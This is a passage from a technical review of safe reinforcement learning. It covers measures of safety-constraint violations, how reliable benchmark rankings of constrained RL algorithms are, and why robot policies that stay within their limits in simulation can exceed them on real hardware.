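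They suggest that on the navigation tasks, hazards lie where the robot needs to go, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the bad episodes also stops the robot from working. On the locomotion tasks, a policy could often be both fast enough to earn well and slow enough to be safe. This explanation is plausible, but some method controlled the tail on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task, so other differences between the two kinds of task could be responsible. When they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, CVaR rose from 41 with one hazard to 397 with sixteen, but it didn't rise at every step and they used only one seed.

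CVaR is still an average, but over fewer episodes. A policy that spends one episode in 400 entirely inside hazards and avoids them in all the others has a CVaR of exactly 25, so it passes.

### When the violations happen

All the measures so far use one total per episode, regardless of the order of events within it. However, process engineers often set limits that apply at every moment, so a reactor that overheats even once violates its limit, even if it stays cool afterward.

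Wachi and colleagues describe a soft and a hard version of such per-step constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le \xi_t \;\text{ for all } t \qquad\qquad \mathbb{P}(c_t \le \xi) = 1 \;\text{ for all } t$$

Here $\xi_t$ and $\xi$ are the limits for a single step. The soft version still averages over episodes. If policy A's unsafe steps are equally likely to fall anywhere in the episode, A and B both have an expected cost of 0.02 at every step, so either both satisfy the constraint or both violate it. Both violate the hard version when $\xi$ is zero. Wachi and colleagues add that hard requirements usually bring more safety and less reward, and that the choice should depend on how much safety the application needs.

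*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) calls constraints that hold only in expectation "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". As a compromise, it requires the plant to be within its limits at each step with probability at least $1-\delta_t$. But small risks per step can add up over an episode. If $\delta_t$ is 0.1 per cent and the steps are independent, an episode of 1,000 steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. If the violations all fall in the same few episodes, the chance can be as low as 0.1 per cent.

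The cost rate, which averages cost per step over all of training, gives even less detail about when costs occurred. Ray and colleagues defended it as the measure most directly tied to the number of unsafe events, but conceded that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. A very long run can also have a low cost rate despite a terrible start. If a robot spends its first 250 episodes entirely inside hazards and its next 9,750 without a violation, its cost rate is 0.025, the same as for a steady cost of 25 per episode.

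Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure of how long violations last. For each episode $\tau$ they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $m_\tau$, and divide it by the episode's length, $l_\tau$. They take the highest value in each batch $D$ of training episodes and average over batches:

$$\mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\right]$$

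EMCC stands for expected maximum consecutive cost steps. In its experiments, the paper reports EMCC separately for each third of training and averages only the worst 10 per cent of batches.

They tested it in a small world where the reward draws the agent towards the middle of a forbidden zone. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. In one version, SAC-Lagrangian's final policies had an average cost of 3.3, within the limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian's averaged 9.4. SAC-Lagrangian also had a slightly lower cost rate over training. Yet in the middle third of training, its EMCC was 0.63, compared with 0.22 for TRPO-Lagrangian. This means that in SAC-Lagrangian's worst batches, the agent stayed in the forbidden zone for well over half an episode at a stretch. For a real robot learning on a hot floor, such long stretches could matter more than the final score.

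EMCC can mislead in the opposite direction. In a harder version of the same world, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of the five methods over the last two thirds of training, at 0.18. It drove straight across the forbidden zone, which takes about 9 of the 50 steps, so each violation was short and its EMCC stayed low. But its final policies averaged a cost of 9, which exceeded the limit.

### When an average is the right measure

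Average limits are still appropriate in some cases. Wagner and colleagues reject them for catastrophic failures but accept them for wear and resource use. If a delivery robot wears down its tyres by an average of 20 units a day, the owner buys new tyres equally often whether the wear is steady or concentrated on a few days. An electricity bill similarly depends on total use.

For each of these costs, a low total in one episode can offset a high total in another. Wagner and colleagues' own example, a robot that has to finish its mission before the battery runs out, fits this pattern less clearly. If the robot recharges between missions, energy saved on one doesn't help when the battery runs out on the next. The designer would do better to limit the chance of running out on any one mission.

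Ray and colleagues also justified having a limit by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the measured cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is sensible for vibration or noise, but harder to apply to collisions with people, where the saturation point is presumably zero.

A limit on average cost can also account for collisions if they are given a higher cost, but someone has to choose that cost. If each collision costs 1,000 and the limit is 25, the policy can still have an average of one collision every 40 episodes. Setting the limit to zero rules this out in theory. Because costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if violations have zero probability, which makes the average constraint equivalent to a hard one.

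In practice, a passing safety score doesn't mean that a policy is safe, as the Point Goal results show. One reason, according to Wagner and colleagues, is that a Lagrangian method's penalty can only go up when the limit is zero, so the outcome depends heavily on the penalty's starting value. The agent may remain unsafe for a long time or become too cautious to do anything.

They also tried raising the limit to 15 for four of the existing methods. On a task that limits the speed of a swimming robot, CPO's share of clean episodes fell from 99 per cent to 0.1 per cent. With an average allowance of 15, it committed a small violation in almost every episode, as policy A did. On Point Goal, however, the higher limit helped. C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, had been avoiding hazards by not doing the task, and its safe reward was −2.2. At a limit of 15, its safe reward rose to 1.2 and 66 per cent of its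 episodes were clean, close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68 per cent. A positive limit can therefore be useful in training even where nobody would accept it as a safety standard, provided that someone scores the finished policy by a stricter measure.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Even the right measure has to be estimated. Vignola and colleagues note that calculating the expected cost exactly would require infinitely many episodes, so experiments average over a finite number. Whether a policy like B passes therefore depends partly on luck. In a test of 100 episodes, B has two disasters on average. It passes if it has two or fewer, which give a score of 20 or less, and fails if it has three or more, which give at least 30. B has about a 68 per cent chance of passing, including a 13 per cent chance of having no disasters at all and looking perfect.

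A run of clean trials does set an upper limit on the violation rate. If the true rate per trial is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Any violation rate above $p_{\max}$ would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty.

| Trials, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
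|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Five flawless demonstrations on a robot are therefore compatible with a policy that fails almost half the time. For larger numbers of trials $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$, so ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. It is possible to run 30,000 episodes overnight in a simulator, but not in a hospital or a power station.

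The formula assumes that the trials are independent and take place under deployment conditions. Simulated episodes are easily made independent, because the simulator draws a new layout each time, but 30,000 of them bound only the violation rate in the simulator. Trials on the real machine may not be independent. If a robot's violations depend mostly on how slippery the floor is, ten runs on the same dry floor in one afternoon are closer to one trial than to ten. The bound also applies to one fixed policy, so earlier trials no longer count after retraining, even if only the seed changed.

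## Are the benchmarks saturated, and are their rankings reliable?

Researchers mostly use the suites to rank algorithms by average score over a handful of seeds. Such a ranking means little if a task has become so easy that all good methods score about the same, or if the order depends more on the seeds, the settings or the choice of suite than on the algorithms. Safe reinforcement learning has both problems, on different tasks.

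### Saturation when there are two scores

A benchmark is saturated when the best methods come so close to the highest possible score that the remaining differences are uninformative. In safe reinforcement learning, the highest possible score depends on the cost limit $d$:

$$R^*(d) = \max_{\pi}\,\{\, J_r(\pi) \;:\; J_c(\pi) \le d \,\}$$

Raising the limit $d$ only adds policies to choose from, so $R^*(d)$ never falls as $d$ grows, but it can fall steeply as $d$ shrinks. A task can therefore be saturated at a limit of 25 and still leave much room for improvement at a limit of zero.

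Nobody knows $R^*(d)$ exactly for the robot tasks. The reward of an agent that ignores the cost can be much too low to serve as an upper bound. On the second level of CRAX's Point Goal task, Tomilin and colleagues trained such an agent with plain PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the general-purpose algorithm that most of their safe methods build on). It earned a reward of 30, while FOCOPS earned 73 within the cost limit. A better sign of saturation is that several well-tuned methods reach the same reward.

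### From the 2019 baselines to near-zero cost

The first Safety Gym results were far from saturated. Ray and colleagues scaled their scores so that unconstrained PPO had a reward of 1 and a cost overrun (cost above the limit) of 1. Averaged over all 18 environments, TRPO-Lagrangian (the Lagrangian method applied to PPO's predecessor, TRPO) cut the overrun to 0.02 but kept only 0.33 of the reward. On the four-legged robot Doggo, the Lagrangian agents earned almost no reward. Constrained Policy Optimization kept 0.78 of the reward on average but also 0.59 of the overrun, so it ranked below TRPO-Lagrangian. The researchers were surprised that simple baselines beat an algorithm designed for constrained problems.

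Four years later, *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reported nearly zero cost on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the robot sees only camera images. The agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the next observation, reward and cost. One version then trains its policy on 15-step sequences simulated by that model, with a Lagrangian penalty on the predicted cost. It earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, and incurred 94.3 per cent less cost.

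A robot can get near-zero cost by staying where it starts, because each episode begins away from any obstacle. SafeDreamer's near-zero cost is impressive because it also matched the reward of a similar agent that ignored the cost on PointGoal1 and PointPush1. The evidence is fairly thin, with five training runs per task and ten test episodes per evaluation.

### The same task at two limits

A much larger study shows how far ordinary Lagrangian methods are from this. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained 2,480 policies on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten seeds per setting. To estimate $R^*(d)$, they fixed the penalty $\lambda$ at 25 values between 0.1 and 10 and plotted the reward and cost for each. They then compared the best of these fixed values with the plain automatic update and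 a PID update, which reacts to the current overrun as well as the accumulated one.

On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, all three methods earned rewards between 22.8 and 24.7. With a limit of 10, the fixed penalty and the plain update stayed within the limit, but their rewards fell to 5.8 and 6.6. The PID version still earned 22.3, but its cost was 27.5, so it had hardly responded to the lower limit.

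SafeDreamer's result on the same task suggests that the collapse is a weakness of these methods, not a property of PointGoal1. The comparison is loose because the agents had different sensors and very different amounts of training. But if one method can earn full reward with almost zero cost, $R^*(10)$ must be far above 6.

The picture across tasks is mixed:

| Task and condition | Result | Saturated? |
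|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, limit 25 | Three Lagrangian versions earn 23 to 25 | Nearly |
| CRAX Point Goal level 1, limit 25 | Four methods, each at its best setting, earn 37.2 to 37.4 | Yes |
| PointGoal1, limit 10 or lower | Rewards of about 6 for two Lagrangian versions; full reward for SafeDreamer | No |
| PointButton1, limit 10 | Best reward within the limit is 0.5, against 5.4 at a limit of 25 | No |
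| Safety-Gymnasium Point Goal level 2, limit 0 | No method in Wagner and colleagues' test exceeds 88% clean episodes | No |
| CRAX Spider Lift level 3, limit 25 | Best reward within the limit is 0.1 | No |
| CRAX from camera images | None of four methods learns five of the eight tasks | No |
| SafeOR-Gym blending and two plant-scheduling tasks | No method gets within 35% of the best possible reward with a cost below 25 | No |

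So it is fair to call PointGoal, the easiest navigation task, saturated at the usual limit, but not at tight limits, and the same is not true of harder tasks. PointGoal is also one of the most popular tasks, and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still tests on it.

Tomilin's team gave their agents camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. On the three tasks the agents could learn, every method earned less reward than it did from ordinary sensor readings. This doesn't contradict the good results from images in 2023, because those came from methods with a world model, which the team didn't test, and the team's tasks are harder than the originals.

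Nobody knows the best achievable performance on Spider Lift, so poor results there are hard to interpret. At level 3, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. The methods may be bad at this, or it may be impossible for any policy. Ramanujam and colleagues know the best achievable performance on SafeOR-Gym, so when every method falls short of it, they can attribute the gap to the methods.

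### CRAX: 24 contests and no overall winner

CRAX, released in June 2026, is the broadest recent comparison of methods on simulated robots. Tomilin and colleagues ran seven safe RL methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and tested each final policy for 128 episodes. A method won if it earned the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25.

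| Method | How it treats cost | Wins out of 24 | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the policy is over the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update to keep expected cost within the limit | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches to reducing cost whenever it is over the limit | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Automatically adjusted penalty | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
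| PPO-PID | Penalty adjusted by a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Cost | Fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the policy its remaining cost budget | 1 | 25% |

No method is best on every task. PPO-Lagrangian stays within the safety limit most often but often earns little reward, while P3O ranks first most often but exceeds the limit in seven of 24 comparisons. FOCOPS ranked first on all three levels of Point Push, but on the first level of a task where a two-legged robot must avoid stepping on hazards, it scored 877 compared with P3O's 9,137.

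The win counts also depend on exactly where the pass mark for cost is set. P3O's seven failures had costs between 25.2 and 29.0, and PPO-Lagrangian's only failure had a cost of 25.3. On the first level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and lost to PPO-Lagrangian, which earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. With a pass mark of 26 and the same trained policies, three of the 24 contests would have a different winner. CRPO would go from three wins to five, FOCOPS from six to five, and PPO-Lagrangian from two to one.

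Some of the wins mean little. One of P3O's wins is a result of 0.1 on Spider Lift, where no algorithm had learned to walk. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, won twice because the cost limit was loose enough that the fastest policy happened to satisfy it, so those two comparisons measured only reward.

Counting harm during training would change the ranking again. P3O has the most wins, but of the four methods that Tomilin's team analysed for this harm, it had the largest overrun during training on every level 1 task except Point Circle. That would count heavily against P3O for someone who plans to train on hardware.

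### How many seeds does a ranking need?

Two training runs with the same algorithm but different seeds can end very differently, because the agent may discover a useful behaviour in one run and never try it in the other. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval around the average score. Tomilin's team trained every method with 20 seeds on the level 1 tasks and measured how the interval narrows with more seeds. On average, it was about ±90 per cent of the score with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five.

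After that, extra seeds narrow the interval slowly. With ten seeds, it was about 5 per cent on Point Goal and Point Circle but still about 30 per cent on Point Push. In the main results, FOCOPS scored 64 on Point Push and P3O scored 48. If both scores have the typical uncertainty for that task, the gap of 16 could easily be due to chance.

Using few seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On Point Push and on a robot-arm task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. Ray and colleagues used three seeds in 2019, and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* still averages one of its charts over three. The large differences that Ray and colleagues found would probably hold with more seeds, but a 10 per cent lead over three seeds is almost no evidence that one method is better than another.

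Variation between seeds matters even more to an operator than to a researcher, because an operator deploys one policy, not an average. On a task where the robot circles inside a boundary, Spoor and colleagues trained with the plain update and a cost limit of 25. The average cost was 19.9, with a standard deviation of 7.7 between seeds. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, about one run in four would end over the limit. Spoor's team ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

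Single results can still be reproducible. Tomilin's team trained PPO-Lagrangian on a speed-limited Ant in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium, using separate implementations of both the physics and the algorithm. Both ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost around 25. This agreement covers one method on one task, so it doesn't show that rankings of several methods are reproducible.

### One setting reverses the order

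The most instructive CRAX result comes from changing an algorithm setting that is chosen before training and is unrelated to safety.

PPO improves a policy in small steps. For an action $a$ in situation $s$, it compares how likely the new and the old policy are to choose it:

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the action turned out well, PPO's objective increases with $r$ only until $r$ reaches $1+\epsilon$. For example, if the old policy chose a good action 40 per cent of the time, the objective stops increasing once the new policy chooses it 52 per cent of the time with $\epsilon$ at 0.3, or 44 per cent with $\epsilon$ at 0.1. A smaller $\epsilon$ therefore tends to make policy updates smaller.

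The main CRAX experiments set $\epsilon$ to 0.3. In a separate test on Point Push with three seeds, Tomilin and colleagues lowered only $\epsilon$, to 0.1. Reward rose from 25 to 81 for PPO-Lagrangian, from 31 to 81 for PPO-PID, and from 34 to 82 for P3O. All three overtook the original winner, FOCOPS, which doesn't use $\epsilon$. FOCOPS had scored 50 in the same test, and the best score Tomilin's team found by varying the settings it does use was 71.

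A threefold jump in all three methods is unlikely to be due to chance, even with the wide intervals that three seeds give. A more likely cause is the default settings, which came from software tuned for walking robots with no safety constraint. FOCOPS may have won partly because it was the only one of the four methods that didn't depend on an unsuitable default.

Giving every method identical settings would not be neutral either, because different shared values can produce different rankings that would each look fair. When the researchers raised another shared setting, which encourages random behaviour, from 0.005 to 0.02, the three PPO-based methods rose to between 70 and 75 and FOCOPS dropped to 29.

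Cost varied much less than reward across configurations. On Point Goal and Point Push, the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one of the configurations tried, so bad tuning mostly made these agents fail at the task rather than act unsafely.

The PID update shows how such problems affect published claims. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reported a new state of the art on Safety Gym and less sensitivity to settings. In Spoor's tests, the PID version failed to meet a limit of 10 on three of four navigation tasks, while the plain update met it on all four. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in stating that the PID version frequently fails to beat the plain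 update.

That verdict may be too harsh. Spoor's team tried only one PID configuration and switched off the part that reacts to the trend in cost, which is central to the 2020 design. In CRAX, PPO-PID overshot the limit less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every level 1 task where either went over, as its inventors intended. Its advantage during training seems real, but it doesn't reliably produce a better final policy.

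The choice of cost limit can change which method ranks best. Of the eight tasks in Spoor's study, only one, a walking robot with a speed limit, had the same best method at both cost limits tested. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, there was no winner because all three versions exceeded it, two of them by about half a unit. Spoor's team recommends testing at several limits, chosen separately for each task.

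### A different suite, a different order

SafeOR-Gym's industrial planning problems give another check. Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight methods, three of which (P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO) also took part in CRAX. Instead of a pass mark, they scored each method by

$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde{R} - (1-\alpha)\tilde{C}$$

where $\tilde{R}$ and $\tilde{C}$ are the reward and the violations, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is how much one cares about reward. They tried 101 values of $\alpha$ and named as best the method that won over the largest share of them, after discarding any method that another beat on both counts.

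TRPO-Lagrangian was best in three of the eight cases in their main comparison, FOCOPS in two, and CRPO in one. P3O, which had the most wins in CRAX, was never best.

The tasks are different, the scoring rule lets a method win while breaking the limit, and CRAX didn't include TRPO-Lagrangian. We can't tell which of these differences moved P3O from first to last among the three shared methods. Two of TRPO-Lagrangian's three wins also came on the plant-scheduling tasks that no method solved, so those wins show only that it failed less badly than the other methods.

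The suite's compressor-maintenance task allows a cleaner comparison because it comes in two versions, with and without random failures. Two methods based on another algorithm, SAC, tied for best without failures, but TRPO-Lagrangian was best with them. Most methods scored about the same in both versions, which suggests that the leaders were close together and a small disturbance reordered them. Random failures are also among the first complications to expect in a real plant.

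### What a ranking can support

A ranking can transfer only if it reflects a stable fact about the algorithms. An engineer who applies the winner of Point Push to a warehouse robot will choose new settings, because the old ones suited another machine. The engineer will also train with new seeds, on a task that is in no suite, under a limit that the warehouse sets. Each of these changes can reverse the ranking in simulation, before the friction, delay or worn parts of a real robot have any effect. If a new value of $\epsilon$ can change the ranking on the same simulated robot, there is no reason to expect the ranking to hold on a new robot.

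Broad findings are more reliable than exact rankings. In Spoor's 16 combinations of task and limit, the plain Lagrangian update never exceeded its limit by more than 3 on average. Lagrangian methods also generally settled close to the limit in the 2019 results and CRAX. This pattern can help someone choose which method to try first, but it has exceptions. On SafeOR-Gym, TRPO-Lagrangian kept its cost within 25 in only five cases, and no other method did so in more.

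If the same algorithm came first at several cost limits and on several benchmark suites, in tests with 20 seeds and equal tuning effort for each method, luck and poor tuning could not explain the ranking. But all the suites might favor the same narrow skill. On Point Goal, the best-tuned methods finish with costs of 24.9 to 25.3, because the limit is 25 and staying further below it gives up reward. A stable ranking could simply identify the algorithm that gets closest to the limit, which is an advantage only where the simulator's costs are also the real ones. Tests on hardware are needed to find out whether the ranking holds there, and even if it does, the top algorithm may not be safe enough to deploy.

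## Why can a policy that meets its constraint in simulation break it on the real system?

A policy needs some margin below its safety limit to absorb errors in the simulator, but training tends to use up that margin. On most tasks with a safety constraint, taking more risk earns more reward, so the best policy within the limit goes right up to it. If the policy is even slightly riskier on the real system than in the simulator, it exceeds the limit.

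### The best permitted policy sits at the limit

Lagrangian methods tend to finish close to the limit $d$, and a perfect training method would do the same. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu et al., 2026) proves that, in a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, every best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly $d$. The proof assumes that at least one policy meets the limit, but that no policy with the highest possible reward does.

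The proof works by mixing two policies. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and someone proposes a careful policy with reward 10 and cost 15 as the best one allowed. A reckless policy earns 20 at a cost of 100. Using the reckless policy in a random 11.8 per cent of episodes and the careful one in the rest raises the average cost to 25, which is still allowed, and the average reward to 11.2. So the careful policy wasn't the best one allowed, and the same argument rules out any other policy whose average cost is below the limit.

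Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, had reached the same conclusion by a slightly different argument. They call such problems "tempting" because every policy that earns more than the best permitted one is unsafe. They also concluded that the best permitted policy is vulnerable because it has no room for error.

The result carries over to a neural network only if the network can represent the best permitted policy, and even then training may not find that policy. Fan and colleagues treat any margin left below the limit as a flaw. Their algorithm pushes a policy's cost up towards the limit whenever it is below, and on a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task it earned more reward than competing algorithms and stayed closer to the limit. This is an improvement by the benchmark's rules, but it removes the margin that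 might have covered the simulator's errors when the policy is moved onto a real robot.

### A robot that has to stop within a metre

Suppose a wheeled robot must always be able to stop within 1 metre, and the reward favours speed. Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, as before. With a simulated friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.8, the highest permitted speed is

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 0.8 \times 9.81 \times 1} \approx 3.96 \text{ metres per second}$$

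and a well-trained policy will drive at that speed. If the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.6, the robot needs 1.33 metres. The simulator was wrong by a quarter, and the robot now breaks its constraint every time it has to stop.

Friction is an error in the dynamics, meaning the way the machine responds to a command. Late commands and sensor errors use up the same metre. So does computing time, because a typical simulator waits while the policy computes its action but a real robot keeps moving. With invented but plausible values, the errors add up as follows, and a slower robot is included for comparison:

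| | At 3.96 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance in the simulator | 1.00 m | 0.25 m |
| Friction is 0.6 instead of 0.8 | +0.33 m | +0.09 m |
| The brake command arrives 0.05 seconds late | +0.20 m | +0.10 m |
| The policy takes 0.03 seconds to compute | +0.12 m | +0.06 m |
| The sensor places the obstacle 10 cm too far away | +0.10 m | +0.10 m |
| Distance the robot really needs | 1.75 m | 0.60 m |

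The slower robot is safe despite all four errors. But it would rank below the faster one on a benchmark, because both have a simulated cost of zero and the faster one earns more reward.

The table leaves out hazards that the simulator doesn't contain. The fast robot will hit a person who steps out half a metre in front of it, even if the simulator models friction, delays and sensors exactly.

### How small errors add up over an episode

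A robot that brakes late also ends up somewhere the simulator didn't predict, and has to choose its next action from there. As and colleagues account for this in their bound on the real cost. In full, the bound (their Lemma 4.1) is

$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J_c^{\phi}(\pi)\big] \;+\; \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_{\phi}(s,a)\big]$$

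The left side is the policy's expected cost on the real system. The first term on the right is its expected cost in simulation, averaged over simulators with different physical constants $\phi$. The other symbols are:

- $D_\phi(s,a)$ is the distance between the next state in simulator $\phi$ and the next state in reality, if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Both can be random, so As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance between the two sets of outcomes when one pairs them up as closely as possible.
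- The expectation over $(s,a)$ covers the situations that the policy meets in simulation, so an error in a situation it never enters doesn't count.
- $L_C$ is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state shifts by one unit.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. A cost $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as a cost now.

The fraction comes from adding up the simulator's errors over an episode. At each simulated step, the robot's next state may differ from the one reality would have produced. If the two are a distance $D$ apart, the expected future cost differs by at most $L_C \times D$. Discounting multiplies this difference by $\gamma$ at the first step, $\gamma^2$ at the second, and so on. These factors sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, a common choice.

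Suppose moving the robot 1 metre closer to a hazard adds at most 20 to its future cost, so $L_C$ is 20. If the simulator misplaces the robot by an average of 1 millimetre per step, the extra term is 99 × 20 × 0.001, or about 2. With an average error of 1 centimetre, the term is about 20. A policy with a simulated cost of 15 is therefore guaranteed to stay within a limit of 20 on the real system if the error is 1 millimetre, but not if it is 1 centimetre.

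The bound is pessimistic because an error that makes the real robot brake sooner than expected counts as much as one that makes it brake later. It also requires future cost to change smoothly with the state. Safety Gym's cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, so if the robot's motion is perfectly predictable, a tiny change in state can add a whole unit of cost and no finite $L_C$ exists. Nobody can calculate the extra term before deployment because, as As and colleagues acknowledge, estimating $L_C$ and $D$ takes data from the real system.

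### Why averaging over simulators can mislead

The usual defence is domain randomisation. An engineer chooses a range for each uncertain physical constant, and the agent trains in many simulators with values drawn from those ranges. The training method solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\phi\big[J_r^\phi(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\phi\big[J_c^\phi(\pi)\big] \le d$$

The constraint applies to the average over simulators. If the policy's expected cost is 0 in half of them and 40 in the other half, the average is 20 and the policy meets a limit of 25. But the robot will run on only one real floor. If that floor resembles the simulators in the second half, the policy's expected cost is about 40, which exceeds the limit.

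Apart from averaging, a policy can break its constraint because every simulator is wrong in the same direction, as an example from As and colleagues shows. A robot makes one choice at the start and then stays permanently in one of two places. One gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. In every simulator, the bold action leads to the rewarding place 51 per cent of the time and the cautious action 50 per cent of the time. On the real system, the figures are 52 and 51. If the cost limit allows exactly a 51 per cent chance of ending up in the rewarding place, domain randomisation picks the bold action, which breaks the limit on the real system. (As and colleagues use a general error $\varepsilon$, which is 1 percentage point here.) The violation is as small as the error, but no choice of weights for the simulators would have prevented it, because they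 all share that error.

Widening the ranges helps only if they apply to the right constants. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a throttle parameter between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in steps until it ran from 0.1 to 0.9. When they tested the policies in a more detailed simulator, the car exceeded its limit even with the widest range. This is probably because the detailed simulator includes forces between tyre and road that the training simulator lacks, and no throttle setting can reproduce them.

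Another simple defence is to train with a stricter limit than the real one, which Spoor's team suggested as a way to handle variation between seeds. In tests by As and colleagues on a physical race car, this reduced the cost but did not bring it within the limit, even with a training limit of zero. They attribute this to Lagrangian methods struggling to reach a limit of zero even in simulation, and to the fact that a stricter limit requires the same extra caution everywhere, including in situations that the simulator predicts well.

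### Guarding against the worst case

A robust CMDP replaces the average with the worst case. The engineer specifies a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible dynamics, called the uncertainty set, and requires the policy to meet the limit under all of them:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}} J_r^{p}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in \mathcal{U}} J_c^{p}(\pi) \le d$$

Training alternates between finding the dynamics under which the current policy does worst and improving the policy under those dynamics. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) lists several ways to find the worst case, such as linear programming or training an adversary agent to propose it. In the example with costs of 0 and 40, the worst case is 40, so the policy fails.

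The guarantee is strong if $\mathcal{U}$ contains the real system, but the method is hard to use. Each improvement to the policy requires a new search for the worst case, which may differ for reward and cost. For instance, a race car with a powerful motor may be the most likely to crash, while one with a weak motor is the slowest to reach the goal. If the worst case is very unlikely, the policy also gives up reward for little benefit.

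### Weighting the bad cases more heavily

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise called RAMU. It doesn't search for a worst case and needs only one training simulator. For each recorded step from state $s$ to state $s'$, it works as follows:

1. It makes five altered versions of the step. Each one stretches or shrinks the movement in every coordinate by a random amount of up to 20 per cent: $\tilde{s}' = s + (s' - s)(1 + x)$, with $x$ between −0.2 and 0.2.
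2. It estimates the future cost from each of the five altered states and sorts the estimates from worst to best.
3. It takes a weighted average that favours the bad outcomes. With the settings in the main experiments, the weights are about 46, 23, 15, 10 and 6 per cent.
4. It trains the policy as usual, using this average as the predicted cost. It treats reward the same way, giving the lowest estimates the most weight.

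If the five estimates are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, the ordinary average is 20, but the weighted average is about 29, which is over a limit of 25. Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting is equivalent to letting an adversary shift a limited amount of probability towards the bad outcomes, so it provides a form of robustness without searching for the adversary's best move.

They tested it on five tasks from the Real-World RL suite with a limit of 100 unsafe steps out of 1,000. They trained every method with five seeds and then ran the policies in simulators with altered physics. Reward and cost are relative to standard safe training:

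| Training method | Tests within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation of the constant that changes in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation of a different constant | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| An adversary takes over 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with more weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

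Domain randomisation works well when the engineer correctly guesses which constant will change, and hardly at all otherwise. RAMU did better on safety without being given that information. Most of its gain came from altering the steps, which raised the pass rate from 51 to 74 per cent even with equal weights. Giving bad outcomes more weight added 6 points. Adversarial training produced policies that were about as safe, but it works by causing unsafe behaviour during training, which rules it out for training on hardware.

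Even the best of these methods broke the limit in nearly one test in five. Queeney and Benosman caution that RAMU's robustness depends on the alterations the user chooses. The standard alteration only stretches movements that occurred in training, so if the robot never slid sideways in the training simulator, it doesn't slide sideways in any of the five altered versions.

### Penalising situations that the simulators predict differently

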